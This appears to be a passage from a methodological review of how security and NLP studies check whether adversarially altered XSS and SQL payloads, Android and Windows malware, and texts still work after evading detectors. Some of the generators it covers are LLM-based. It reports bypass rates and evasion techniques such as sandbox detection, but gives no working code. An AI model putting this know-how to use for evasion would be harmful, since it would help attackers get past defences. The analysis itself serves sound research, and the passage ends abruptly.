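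A browser test can catch a script that no longer runs. Gabbireddy and Saha (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, ran original and altered payloads in a controlled browser and recorded alerts, console messages, network requests and errors. An altered payload passed if its record matched the original's. They generated 1,000 altered payloads with fixed pairs of alterations and tested a random 200, of which 88 (44%) passed. The pass rate ranged from 3% for one pair of alterations to 77% for another, so the overall rate depends heavily on how often each pair appears in the sample.

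They also asked an unnamed language model to rewrite payloads, and 15 of 100 attempts passed. After they trained the model further on altered payloads that had passed the browser test, 22 of 100 passed, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

These pass rates are far below the 93% to 94% of escaped payloads that kept an attack's structure in the study by Pasini and colleagues. The studies altered different payloads in different ways, so the comparison cannot show how many failures a structure check misses. But the gap suggests that researchers should not assume the number is small.

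The browser test can pass a broken payload if the original does nothing on the test page, because a broken version that also does nothing will match it. Gabbireddy and Saha do not report how many originals had a visible effect. A working payload may also fail the test if it triggers an extra error message. Gabbireddy and Saha also say that a payload could behave differently in another browser or on another site.

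In *GenXSS*, Babaey and Ravindran (2025) tested newly written scripts instead of altered ones, so they had no originals to compare them with. They tried each script on a public website built for practising such attacks. The language model GPT-4o wrote 264 scripts, of which 220 were valid, and Gemini Pro wrote 220, of which 140 were valid. Babaey and Ravindran report that 80% of GPT-4o's scripts got past a widely used firewall, but this counts only the valid ones. Of all 264 scripts, 174 (66%) were valid and got past it.

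### Comparing query results

For SQL injection, the natural evidence that a payload still works is what the database returns. In *AdvSQLi*, Qu, Ling and colleagues (2024) built six small web services by connecting each of two versions of MySQL, a common database system, to three deliberately vulnerable scripts, two written for different versions of PHP and one in Python. They wrote 100 payloads by hand and filled the databases with matching tables and records, so that each original payload had something to retrieve.

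They altered these payloads with two methods, producing about 10,000 versions with each, and sent them to the services without a firewall. A version was valid if it produced the same result as its original. The test covered several kinds of injection, including "blind" ones, where the attacker infers the data from how a page behaves instead of reading it directly.

Qu and colleagues tested two methods. Their own parses the payload into a tree of its parts and replaces parts only with others that a hand-written grammar lists as equivalent. All of its versions passed. The other method comes from *WAF-A-MoLE*, in which Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues (2020) argued that each of their edits preserves meaning because of some rule of the language. For example, SQL ignores capitalisation in its keywords, so changing it should have no effect. Half of the versions made with these edits were invalid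 after four steps.

The main problem was that the software applied edits by searching for character patterns without parsing the command, so an edit meant for the operator "or" could also change the first two letters of "order". The database then received a word it did not recognize, even though the replacement operator was equivalent to "or". Such mistakes add up over several steps. If each step had an independent 16% chance of breaking a payload, about half of the payloads would be broken after four steps, since 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5.

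The mistakes also caused no visible errors, because a detector classifies a payload whether or not it still works. Other researchers have since relied on the edits. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023), for example, calls them functionality-preserving and uses them to train detectors.

Qu and colleagues did not run the payloads behind their main success rates. These payloads came from two public datasets and were too varied for the team to build matching databases quickly. On one detector, the older method succeeded 42.6% of the time and the new one 91.4%. If half of the older method's successes were invalid, its valid success rate would be about 21%. This is a rough guess, because the datasets contained different payloads, and broken payloads may escape detection more or less often than working ones.

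The new method's perfect score also calls for some caution, because the 10,000 versions all came from the same 100 originals and so are not independent tests. The team wrote those originals itself. Even if the 100 had been a random sample of real payloads, finding no failures would be compatible with the method breaking up to about 3% of real payloads. The team says it knows of no practical way to check equivalence other than comparing results, and that it cannot guarantee equivalence in every case.

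### Queries that run without error

A simpler test is whether the database runs the command. *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures* (Karakoc and Yilmaz, 2026) applied this test to seven payload generators, most of them based on language models, using a vulnerable website connected to MySQL. Between 21% and 64% of the payloads ran, depending on the generator. During generation, the three best generators had already discarded payloads that caused an error, and the paper does not explain why more than a third of the rest still failed the final test.

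A command can run without doing any harm. Of 5,000 payloads from one generator, 813 (16.3%) passed a rule-based firewall at its lowest setting. Karakoc and Yilmaz sorted those 813 by hand. They judged 11.2% malformed and another 29.3% harmless because they only added a condition that is always true, such as 1=1. Excluding both groups lowers the share that passed to 9.7%.

Their judgment about always-true conditions is open to question. Qu and colleagues introduce SQL injection with an example in which such a condition makes a website return all users' records instead of one user's. Whether the condition does harm depends on the command around it. A test that checks only for errors would accept both harmful and harmless cases, but comparing the returned records could distinguish them.

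Karakoc and Yilmaz also combine validity and evasion in a misleading way. They report an average "bypass rate" of 22.73% for the generator they rank best. That number matches the average of eleven figures in their results, which are the shares of payloads that passed each of ten firewalls and the 64.20% that ran on the database. Averaged over the firewalls alone, this generator's rate is 18.6%, and a different generator does best, with 20.6%.

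Averaging the execution rate into a generator's score raises the score for valid payloads even if none of them passes a firewall. A valid success rate must count only payloads that both run and pass the firewall. One firewall let through 74.56% of the best generator's payloads, but the share that both passed and ran could be anywhere from 39% to 64%. Simonetto and colleagues' malware results had a similar gap between the rates for meeting each condition and the rate for meeting both.

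### What the page and query oracles can miss

Pasini and colleagues' oracle compares the altered payload with an empty template, so it can show only that the payload still does something to the page. It would accept an altered payload that adds a link leading nowhere, even if the original added a script that copies a visitor's login details. Qu and colleagues compare the altered payload with the original, so a version that retrieves the wrong records fails. Their check is much closer to testing whether the payload still does what the original did.

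A test that compares query results can still accept a broken payload if the test data don't reveal the difference. For example, the original payload might return every user, while a faulty edit returns only users numbered below 100. In a test database with three users, numbered 1 to 3, both return the same three records. On a website with 5,000 users, the altered version would miss all but 99. More varied test data would expose this error, although no finite set of records can rule out every such coincidence. The commands may also return the same results but differ in other ways, such as what they write to the database, which researchers would miss unless they recorded that too.

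The stricter comparison can also reject payloads that would do damage. If the original payload retrieves names and passwords and the altered one retrieves only the passwords, the results differ, but most attackers would be satisfied. The altered payload is valid by the standard of Gilmer and colleagues, who require only that an attack still deliver its harm. The page oracle could accept a similarly reduced script because it does not compare the script with the original.

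Both oracles may reject a working payload that does not suit the test site. An attack written for one part of a page may do nothing in another. Qu and colleagues had to adapt their alterations to different ways of sending a request, because a character that is harmless in one can cause problems in another. When Karakoc and Yilmaz reran two of their generators with 11 starting examples adapted to how their test website handled input, the share of payloads that ran rose from 37% to 81% for one generator and from 28% to 98% for the other. The new examples may also have been better in other ways, but some of the payloads that failed the first time might well have worked on a different website.

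## Running altered malware and comparing its behaviour

A web payload usually has one main effect, and a test page or database can reveal it within seconds. A malicious program may open files, start other programs and contact a server over several minutes. Researchers can't safely run it on an ordinary computer, so they run it in a sandbox and record what it does. Analysts first used sandboxes to study suspicious programs by hand, and later automated the work to keep up with the number of new samples. The survey *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (2018) cites one antivirus company that received more than 600,000 a day.

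Researchers can check an altered file by running it and the original in the same sandbox and comparing records of their behaviour. The most informative record is usually an execution trace, which lists the system functions a program calls. A program needs these functions for almost everything it does outside its own memory, such as reading a file or sending a message. If the original calls a function and the altered file never does, part of the program may have stopped working.

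### What earlier studies tested

Most studies have tested less thoroughly. *DroidBreaker* reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and noted how far the researchers had tested their altered apps. The table below lists the tests from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What a pass shows | Earlier attacks whose testing stopped here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The app builds | The altered parts fit into a complete app file | 2 |
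| It installs | Android accepts the file | 1 |
| It starts | The app opens without crashing at once | 3 |
| Its log is clean | The app runs without fatal errors, or writes the messages the researchers expect | 4 |
| Its trace matches | The app calls the same monitored functions as the original | 0 |

None of the ten compared execution traces. Even the lower tests often covered only a few apps, which researchers inspected by hand. Malicious code often runs in the background without displaying anything or writing to the log, so an app can pass the first four tests even if its malicious part no longer works.

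In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap for Windows. Seven of the eleven earlier attacks they list, including the filler-byte attack from *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, came with no practical test of whether the altered programs still worked.

### Scores at each step of the ladder

*DroidBreaker* then tested apps from three of the ten attacks and from a new attack of its own. The three were ADE (2020), AdvDroidZero (2023), and the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which adds inactive code to an app.

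| Source of the altered apps | Built and installed | No fatal errors | Trace matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as released | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after a first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after a second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
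| The team's own attack | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The software released by Pierazzi and colleagues built only 4 of 100 apps for one detector and none for another. The team traced this to a mismatch between two of its tools and repaired it. All 100 apps then built and installed, which was enough to pass the smoke test. But none of the 50 that the team ran got past start-up, because Android rejected some of the code that the tools had added.

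In 2019, Pierazzi and colleagues launched their own altered apps on an emulator, which should have exposed such a fault. The newer tests used a later version of Android, and the team had trouble finding tool versions that worked together, so some of the failures may be due to the software's age.

After the second repair, all 50 apps ran without fatal errors. The paper's table lists 32 of them as passing the trace comparison but its text gives 38, so the pass rate was either 64% or 76%. The team attributes the failures to the conditions placed around the added code, which still influenced how the apps ran, so some calls never happened. If that is right, the failures came from the attack's own changes and not just from faulty tools, even though those changes left the original code alone and should have been harmless.

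ADE's perfect smoke-test score also needs a caveat, because it covers only apps that had already been built successfully. ADE's software built no apps from the team's data, so the team tested apps that ADE's creators had published.

### How an app passes the trace test

The trace test in *DroidBreaker* works as follows:

1. List the Android functions that the original app uses and that matter for security or behaviour, such as those for storage and networking.
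2. Install the original on a phone. One program works through the app's screens in a fixed order while another records which of the listed functions the app calls.
3. Reset the phone and repeat the procedure with the altered app, using the same list.
4. Reject the altered app if its log contains a fatal error.
5. Reject it if the log shows that code the attack added has run, because that code should stay inactive.
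6. Reject it if the original called any listed function that the altered app did not.
7. Otherwise, accept it.

The team ran each pair of apps for four minutes. It used a real phone because many malicious apps can detect an emulator and some of the apps would not install on one.

Step 6 checks only whether the original's monitored calls occur again, not their order, their number or the data they carry. Suppose an app copies the user's contacts and sends them to a server. If a faulty edit damages the server's address, the altered app may still call the same functions for reading contacts and opening a connection, and so pass, even though the contacts never reach the server. An altered app also passes automatically if the original made no monitored calls during the test, because there are no calls to look for. The browser test that Gabbireddy and Saha used for web payloads has the same weakness.

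The rule can also reject working apps. It compares one run of the original app with one run of the altered app, and a call may be missing from the altered app's run by chance. Working through the screens in a fixed order should reduce such differences, but the team does not report comparing two runs of the same unaltered app. Without that control, it is hard to tell how many of the 18 apps that failed after the second repair were really damaged.

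The samples are also small. If the 50 apps were a random sample, 32 passes would be compatible with a true pass rate of about 50% to 76%, and the range for the team's own attack would be about 81% to 97%. The gap between the two attacks is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers who designed the test also had a conflict of interest, because they were promoting a rival attack of their own. They investigated the four failures among their own apps and blamed outside tools for all of them. Two of the apps broke even when the team unpacked and rebuilt them without changes, but the altered versions are still invalid. In the other two cases, the monitoring program could not reconstruct the full trace, so the apps may have worked. The same monitoring fault could have caused some of the failures among the other attacks' apps.

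The audit therefore gives stronger evidence that tests were missing than that apps were broken. It found that none of the ten earlier attacks included a trace comparison, but it measured the consequences for only three. The team rated five of the other seven as likely to preserve function well but reported no test runs for them.

### From 84% to 48%

AdvDroidZero fooled one detector with 84% of its apps. The *DroidBreaker* team multiplied this by the share of apps that passed the trace test and arrived at 48%. (The published share, 56%, would give 47%, so the team probably used an unrounded figure.)

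The result is an estimate of the valid success rate, because the team did not count the apps that both fooled this detector and worked. Multiplying the two rates is correct only if apps that fool the detector are as likely to work as the rest. Otherwise, the two rates give only a range, as with the firewall results of Karakoc and Yilmaz. Here the range is 40% to 56%. Heavily altered apps might be more likely both to escape detection and to break, in which case the true rate would be near the lower end.

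The 50 apps in the trace test also seem to come mainly from those that had already built and installed, since 42 of them ran without fatal errors, while only 66 of 100 had passed the smoke test. If the 84% includes apps that never built, the valid success rate could be lower than 56%, though even 56% would be far below the reported rate.

### Allowing for normal variation

A program rarely behaves in exactly the same way twice. Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024), in *Tarallo*, list reasons including the state of the network, the order in which the operating system schedules tasks, and random choices or waiting periods that malware authors build in. A check that required identical traces would reject many working files, so several Windows studies first measure how much the original program's behaviour varies between runs.

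Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, compared the behaviour of original malware with versions altered by an attack called MalGuise. They recorded the sequence of system calls from each program and computed the edit distance between the original and altered sequences, counting calls instead of characters. They divided this distance by the length of the longer sequence, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If the original makes 200 calls and the altered version makes the same 200 plus 10 more, the result is 10/210, or about 0.05.

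To decide how large a distance was acceptable, they ran each original malware program twice and measured the distance between the two runs. They set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of these distances, so about one original in 200 would fail when compared with its own second run. An altered file passed if its distance from the original was below the threshold.

More than 91% of MalGuise's files passed for every detector tested. For an earlier attack that rewrites a program's bytes, between 39.2% and 50.8% passed. The paper describes this rate as below 50%, but one of the six results was 50.8%. Only about 0.5% of unaltered programs fail, so normal variation is unlikely to explain most of these failures.

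Ling and colleagues drew the files for this test from those that had already fooled the detector, so multiplying the attack success rate by the share of files that passed gives the valid success rate. Against one detector, MalGuise had an attack success rate of 97.47%, and 91.84% of the sampled successes passed the behaviour test, so its valid success rate was about 89.5%.

The method's main weakness is that it uses a single threshold for every program. Malware that behaves erratically raises the threshold, even for programs whose behaviour hardly varies. If the threshold were 0.3, a program that normally makes the same 100 calls could lose 29 of them and still pass. The test is therefore likely to be too lenient for stable programs and may be too strict for the most erratic ones.

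*PhantomCall* (2026), which describes a later attack on Windows detectors, addresses this problem with a version of the same test. The researchers ran each program three times and set its threshold from the variation between those runs. Three runs allow only three comparisons, so the thresholds are rough, but an erratic program no longer affects the threshold for a stable one.

Of 1,706 altered files, 64 failed because their behaviour diverged from the original's, and 83 failed because their traces were too short. A short trace can mean that the file crashed or that the sandbox recorded too little to judge. Counting all 147 as broken gives a pass rate of 91.4%, while leaving out the 83 unclear cases raises it to 96.1%. How a study treats inconclusive runs can therefore matter more than the exact threshold.

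### Five runs before and five after

Digregorio and colleagues needed a different rule because their attack is meant to change a program's trace. It targets detectors that classify programs by their behaviour, and it works by making a program issue extra calls. An edit distance would count every added call as damage. For instance, if an attack added 27 calls to a trace of 100, the distance would be 27/127, or about 0.21, even if the program still did everything it did before.

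They ran each program five times before altering it and five times after. Calls that appeared in every usable run of the original formed its core behaviour. The altered program passed if each core call appeared, with the same parameters, in at least one of its five runs. This invented example uses three runs for brevity.

| Run | Calls |
| --- | --- |
| Original, first run | Open, read, connect, send |
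| Original, second run | Open, read, connect |
| Original, third run | Open, read, connect, send |
| **In every original run** | Open, read, connect |
| Altered, first run | Open, read, extra call |
| Altered, second run | Open, connect, extra call |
| Altered, third run | Open, read, extra call |
| **In at least one altered run** | Open, read, connect, extra call |

The altered program passes because it performs each required action (opening, reading and connecting) in at least one of its three runs. But it never reads a file and connects to the server in the same run, and it never sends anything. The rule does not require sending because the original program did not always send, although sending may be the harmful part.

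Digregorio and colleagues found that 89% of altered programs passed. They call this a lower bound because random variation might explain some of the failures. Variation within single runs probably explains few of them. If a call occurs independently in half of all runs, it will appear in all five original runs and none of the five altered ones only about once in 1,000 cases. The chance is even smaller for more common or rarer calls. A program with dozens of such calls could occasionally fail this way.

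A change in conditions between the two sets of runs seems a more likely cause of false rejections. If a server that the malware contacts went offline after the original runs, the same calls would be missing from all five altered runs. But the rule can also accept damaged programs, as the example shows, so the true share of working programs could be above or below 89%.

The pass rates in these studies are close together, at 89% for this attack, just over 91% for MalGuise and 86% to 97% for the versions of PhantomCall's attack. They don't show which attack does the least damage to the malware, because a file that passes one of the three tests could fail another.

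### Testing the changes on harmless programs

Some malware behaves differently when it detects a sandbox, so Kozák and colleagues tested their alterations on ordinary programs instead. They took 100 harmless programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 and applied one kind of change at a time. They ran each program three times before the change and three times after it, and compared three features:

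- the system functions it called
- the processes it started
- the sandbox's "signatures", which are predefined patterns of behaviour such as opening system files.

A feature matched if it agreed at least 95% with one of the three reports on the original program. Kozák and colleagues chose 95% because all the unaltered programs reliably matched themselves at that threshold. They call a change successful if at least two of the three features matched. A program could therefore pass even if its system calls had changed considerably, as long as it started the same processes and triggered the same broad patterns.

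The procedure printed in the paper is more lenient than this description. It adds up matches over all three runs of the altered program and accepts a total of two, so one feature that matched in two runs would be enough, even if the other two features never matched.

The test still showed large differences between editing tools. One kind of change left 4 of the 100 programs valid with one tool and 98 with the researchers' own. Another kind left at least 99 valid with every tool. A general claim that a type of change is safe therefore means little unless researchers have tested the tool that makes the change.

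Testing the changes in advance is quick, because nobody has to run every finished file. The main drawback is that changes that are safe alone can break a file when combined, and small risks also add up, as they did for the SQL payloads. The attack could make up to 50 changes to one file. If each had an independent 1% chance of breaking the file, only about 61% of files would still work after all 50. Many files needed fewer changes, but the researchers did not run the finished malware to check how much of it still worked. One of their changes left only 66 of the 100 programs valid, and they appear to have kept it in the attack. Their reported evasion rate of 53.84% is therefore not a valid success rate.

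Harmless programs may also be less likely than malware to break when altered. Ling and colleagues inspected the MalGuise files that had stopped working and found two main causes. Some of the malware stored extra data outside the standard file format, and some contained code that ignored the usual conventions for calling functions. Both are probably less common in programs that come with Windows, so a test on those programs could miss such failures.

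### Behaviour that never appears

Comparing traces is useful only if the original program shows its malicious behaviour in the sandbox. If it detects the sandbox and does nothing malicious, the altered version will probably do the same. The traces will then match, and the altered file will pass even though the test never ran its malicious code.

It is unclear how often this happens. The *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) cites widely varying estimates of the share of malware that tries to evade analysis, including 0.03%, 25.56% and 81.40%. The estimates probably differ so much because they use different samples and definitions of evasion, and none of them measures how many files in a given validity test passed by doing nothing.

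A more realistic sandbox should help, but what counts as realistic changes over time. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) considers malware that checks for the signs of AI software expected on a normal computer and treats their absence as evidence of a sandbox. The study also cites earlier work showing that a machine's state can change what malware does. Both versions of a program therefore need to start from the same state, which is why the DroidBreaker test resets the phone between runs.

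Other malware waits for a trigger, such as a date, a user's action or an instruction from a server, rather than hiding. Digregorio and colleagues ended their Windows runs after five minutes, so a program that waits for ten minutes would have shown almost nothing. They also replaced the sandbox's random clicks with fixed ones. This makes the runs easier to compare, but every run tends to explore the same parts of the program. Random clicks would reach more of the program, but the runs would vary more.

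Servers are a particular problem because many disappear soon after the malware becomes known. *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware* (2025) presents a sandbox for malware that attacks small Linux-based devices. The sandbox can replay a server's responses on demand, so the malware receives the same instructions in every run. The researchers built it to study malware in general, but replaying responses would also remove one source of false rejections when comparing an original with an altered version.

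Researchers can also exclude programs that do too little to judge. In one of their main experiments, Digregorio and colleagues left out malware that made fewer than 15 recorded calls. This removes the comparisons with the least behaviour to compare, but a program can easily make 15 calls while starting up and checking its surroundings, before it does any harm.

### The cost of running every file

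All these remedies take time. Digregorio and colleagues ran each file ten times, for up to five minutes each time, which can take 50 minutes per file. At that rate, testing 1,000 files would take about a day, even with the 35 virtual machines they used. More runs would measure normal variation better and longer runs would reveal more behaviour, but either would make testing take longer.

This is why Ling and colleagues tested only a random 10% of the files that had fooled each detector. For most detectors that still meant hundreds of files, enough to estimate the pass rate to within a few percentage points. That estimate is enough to correct a success rate, but anyone who wanted a full set of valid files for training would have to test the other 90% too.

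### Why matching traces do not prove equivalence

Digregorio and colleagues point out that no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent, because it would also solve the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and no program can do this for every case. A proof may still be possible for a particular pair of programs, but test runs do not prove equivalence. Testing covers only a few runs in one environment, and Ling and colleagues accept that their test cannot guarantee the same behaviour in other environments.

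Even within a single run, a trace leaves out much of what a program does. Suppose ransomware opens each of a victim's files, scrambles the contents, saves the file and then demands payment. If a faulty edit disables the scrambling, the program may still open and save every file. The trace would list the same function names, but the files would be unharmed. Recording the parameters of each call, as Digregorio and colleagues did, might reveal the difference if the sandbox stores the data the program writes. It would also make normal variation harder to handle, because parameters such as temporary file names can change from run to run.

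Altered malware can also behave differently from the original and still do the same harm. A program that skips a routine check for updates but still steals passwords would fail a strict comparison, though Gilmer and colleagues would count it as valid. The researchers who attacked PDF classifiers tested for harm more directly by looking for malicious network activity. This requires knowing in advance what harm each file does, which is manageable for a small, well-studied collection but much harder for thousands of samples from hundreds of malware families.

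## Asking people whether altered text keeps its label and meaning

Researchers usually check whether an altered text is still valid by asking people to read it, because text has its effect on readers and can't be tested in a sandbox like a program. The results vary widely, partly because researchers ask different questions and partly because they combine the answers in different ways.

In their questionnaire for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed people the altered text alone to test its label, and beside the original to test its meaning. People who see only the altered text read it as an ordinary reader would. Raters who also see the original may be too generous, because it helps them understand a garbled sentence, or too harsh, because they notice a change they would otherwise have missed.

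Researchers also ask people to guess whether a machine altered the text. This measures suspicion, not validity.

### Small checks by attack designers

The people who designed the attacks ran many of the early checks themselves. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones. They shuffled 100 altered film reviews and 100 altered sentence pairs with the originals and asked two native English speakers to judge them. The sentence pairs came from an inference task, in which the reader decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

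The original and altered versions had the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. With 100 texts per task, these results are compatible with true rates of about 85% to 96% for reviews and 77% to 91% for sentence pairs. Some of the mismatches may be ordinary disagreement, because people do not always agree about unaltered reviews.

The judges then compared each altered text with its original. Jin and colleagues counted "similar" as 1, "ambiguous" as 0.5 and "dissimilar" as 0. The scores averaged 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs. An average of 0.91 could mean that 9 of 100 reviews were rated dissimilar and the rest similar, or that 18 were rated ambiguous and none dissimilar.

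The lower agreement on inference makes sense, because changing a single word is more likely to change the label. If the first sentence describes a kid running, it follows that "a kid is running", but not that "a girl is running". Replacing "kid" with "girl" in a film review probably wouldn't change the opinion.

Checks this small were normal. Dyrmishi and colleagues listed 15 earlier text attacks, of which three had no human check and eight had checks with six people or fewer.

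### 378 readers and nine attacks

Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 adults, about half of them through a crowdsourcing website and the rest through LinkedIn and university networks. They ran nine word-replacement attacks on models trained on three sets of film and service reviews, and kept texts of at most 50 words. Each participant first labelled five altered texts mixed with five originals, and judged whether a computer had altered each one. Later, each participant compared four other altered texts with their originals.

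The answer counts in the table are for the label question. The meaning scores run from 1 ("no", the meaning is not preserved) to 4 ("yes").

| Attack | Answers | Labelled correctly (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Judged computer-altered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAE | 233 | 55.4 | 1.70 | 50.6 |
| CLARE | 195 | 55.4 | 1.70 | 55.9 |
| PSO | 222 | 63.5 | 1.99 | 68.5 |
| BERT-Attack | 194 | 71.1 | 2.07 | 63.9 |
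| PWWS | 226 | 74.8 | 2.09 | 65.5 |
| FGA | 101 | 84.2 | 2.67 | 46.5 |
| TextFooler | 192 | 85.9 | 2.47 | 61.5 |
| Kuleshov | 205 | 86.8 | 2.09 | 63.9 |
| IGA | 88 | 87.5 | 2.58 | 59.1 |
| All altered texts | 1,656 | 71.9 | 2.11 | 60.3 |
| Originals | | 88.8 | | 21.4 |

For the last four attacks, participants labelled the altered texts about as accurately as the originals. But each had only 88 to 205 answers, so a difference of several percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

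Texts altered by Kuleshov's attack usually kept their label but not all of their meaning. People chose the correct label for 86.8% of them, but the average meaning score was just above 2, which stood for "somehow" preserved. A study that asked only about labels would suggest that the attack did little damage to the texts.

BAE and CLARE did worst at preserving label and meaning, yet their texts were among the least suspicious. Both use a language model to find words that fit the surrounding sentence. A word can fit and still mean the opposite of the one it replaces, so natural-sounding text is not evidence that an example is valid.

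People recognised 60.3% of the altered texts, but this should be compared with the 21.4% of originals that they also suspected. With equal numbers of each, they would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues had also told them beforehand that a program might have replaced some words. Readers who do not expect this would probably recognise fewer altered texts.

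The questionnaire asked whether each text followed the rules of grammar, but the paper reports the answers as the share of texts with errors. By that measure, BERT-Attack made the fewest errors of the nine attacks and CLARE the most. When participants also saw the originals and were asked whether the attack had added errors, the order reversed, with BERT-Attack worst and CLARE best. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted "yes, it follows the rules" as "yes, it has errors". If so, the paper's surprising finding that people were less suspicious of ungrammatical texts is also reversed.

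### How many labels really changed

Participants gave 28.1% of the altered texts the wrong label, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the alterations changed how people understood those texts. But participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the original texts. Some people answer carelessly, and some reviews are ambiguous or have the wrong label in the dataset.

These ordinary errors can be removed from the estimate. Suppose people mislabel 11.2% of all texts, altered or not, and let v be the share of altered texts that kept their label. People choose the original label for 88.8% of those texts and, by mistake, for 11.2% of the texts whose label reversed. Therefore

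0.888v + 0.112(1 − v) = 0.719,

which gives v ≈ 0.78. On these assumptions, about 22% of the labels reversed, not 28%. Simply subtracting 11 from 28 would give 17%, which is too low because some mistakes hide a reversal by matching the original label.

The true figure could be lower still. Participants rated the altered texts as less clear than the originals (2.60 against 3.44 on a four-point scale), so they probably misread valid altered texts more often than originals.

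However, an altered text may also express no clear opinion. The questionnaire offered only "positive" and "negative", so people who could not tell had to guess, and about half of their guesses would match the original label. If guessing explained the whole drop in accuracy, 44% of the altered texts would have no clear opinion. The 28% figure therefore overstates how many labels reversed, but it may understate how many texts stopped conveying the original opinion.

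### Requiring several people to agree

One person's judgment of a single text is unreliable, so benchmarks usually collect several. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built AdvGLUE, a widely used test set, from the output of many attacks. They trained crowd workers on unaltered examples and kept only those who got at least 85% right. Five workers then labelled each altered text, which passed if at least four chose the original label.

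The qualified workers labeled unaltered film-review sentences correctly 89.2% of the time. The next table uses that figure to estimate how often a text would pass under different rules, assuming raters err independently and guess when a text is unclear. A text passes if the required number of raters give it its original label.

| Rule | Label kept (%) | Unclear (%) | Label reversed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
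| One rater | 89 | 50 | 11 |
| Majority of five | 99 | 50 | 1 |
| At least four of five | 91 | 19 | Below 0.1 |
| All of three | 71 | 13 | 0.1 |

A majority vote corrects individual mistakes, but half of the unclear texts still pass. The four-vote rule rejects most of the unclear texts, but it also rejects about 9% of the clear, valid ones. It rejects more valid texts when the task is harder. On one inference task, single workers were right only 80.4% of the time, so the four-vote rule would reject about a quarter of even the unaltered examples.

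Raters do not err independently, because some sentences mislead most readers. A majority vote was right on 95.0% of the unaltered film-review sentences, below the 99% expected if errors were independent.

### What the AdvGLUE filter removed

AdvGLUE's filtering removed an average of 85.8% of the candidates for film-review sentiment and 87.1% for RTE, an inference task. Wang and colleagues' breakdown of the five attacks that alter individual words does not support their claim that around 90% of the examples from existing attacks either changed the meaning or misled human annotators. The table shows what happened to every 100 candidates.

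| Outcome | Film reviews | Inference (RTE) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed: did not fool the other models | 61.5 | 56.0 |
| Removed: too many words changed | 16.0 | 21.4 |
| Removed: fewer than four raters agreed | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Removed: raters agreed on a different label | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| Kept | 10.4 | 9.5 |

Wang and colleagues discarded most candidates before people checked them. They wanted examples that would fool many models, so they removed any that failed to fool all three of the models they used to build the set, though a text removed this way could still be valid. They also removed texts with more than 15% of the words changed, although some of those would probably have kept their labels too.

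About 22 of every 100 film-review candidates reached the raters. Of these, 36% failed because too few raters agreed, 18% failed because the raters agreed on a different label, and 46% passed. For inference, the figures were 32%, 26% and 42%. The total failure rates, 54% and 58%, are high but far below 90%, and only 18% to 26% of the rated texts had clearly changed their label.

When raters disagree about an altered text, the alteration may have destroyed its meaning, or the original may already have been borderline. Wang and colleagues did not put the originals through the same filter, so the two causes are hard to separate. They did measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.74 for unaltered film-review sentences and 0.26 for the altered ones before human filtering. The alterations therefore made many texts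 harder to classify, even where they did not reverse the label.

The first filter, which required an example to fool three models, may also have left raters with a higher share of invalid texts than the attacks normally produce. If an alteration really turns a negative review into a positive one, every accurate model should change its answer, so examples whose label has changed are more likely to pass the filter.

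The filter could also accept texts whose meaning had changed, because raters judged only the labels. In one published example, the task was to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. An attack changed "influenced your life" to "infected your life" in one question, and the pair kept its label as equivalent. The raters presumably treated "infected" as a slip. That is reasonable when checking labels, but raters strictly comparing meaning might have rejected the pair.

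Texts with misspellings passed more often than texts with replaced words. For the attack that mainly adds typing errors, 78% of the film-review texts that reached the raters passed, compared with 35% to 50% for the other four attacks. Readers can usually tell what a misspelled word was meant to be, but they assume a replacement word is the intended one.

### Sentiment compared with abuse

Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran a larger label check for *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million altered texts. They sampled 5,581 texts across twelve attacks and asked five crowd workers to score each on a five-point scale, either from negative to positive or from harmless to toxic. A text counted as keeping its label if its median score was on the correct side of the midpoint, 3, or exactly 3 for a neutral text.

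Overall, 67.6% of the texts kept their label. The rate was 48% to 52% for the three sentiment datasets and about 81% for the three datasets of abusive comments.

Abusive comments probably keep their label more often than reviews do because a hostile comment often contains several insults, and changing one leaves the rest. For example, one attack altered the word "moron" in a comment that went on to call people fools. In a short review, the opinion may depend on a single word. Another attack changed "dissatisfied with the movie" to "satisfied with the movie", which a model should classify as more positive.

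The scoring may also favour the abuse datasets. All the original texts from those datasets were toxic, so a worker who tended to score everything as toxic would raise the share that kept its label. The sentiment datasets contained both positive and negative texts, so a worker who leaned towards one label would raise the share for one group and lower it for the other.

Asthana and colleagues report no scores for unaltered texts, which makes the sentiment results hard to interpret. A lukewarm review might get a median score of 3 and fail even without being altered. If 20% of the original reviews would have failed, about two-fifths of the failures would not be due to the attacks.

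### One attack, four pass rates

All four studies tested TextFooler on short reviews, with very different results.

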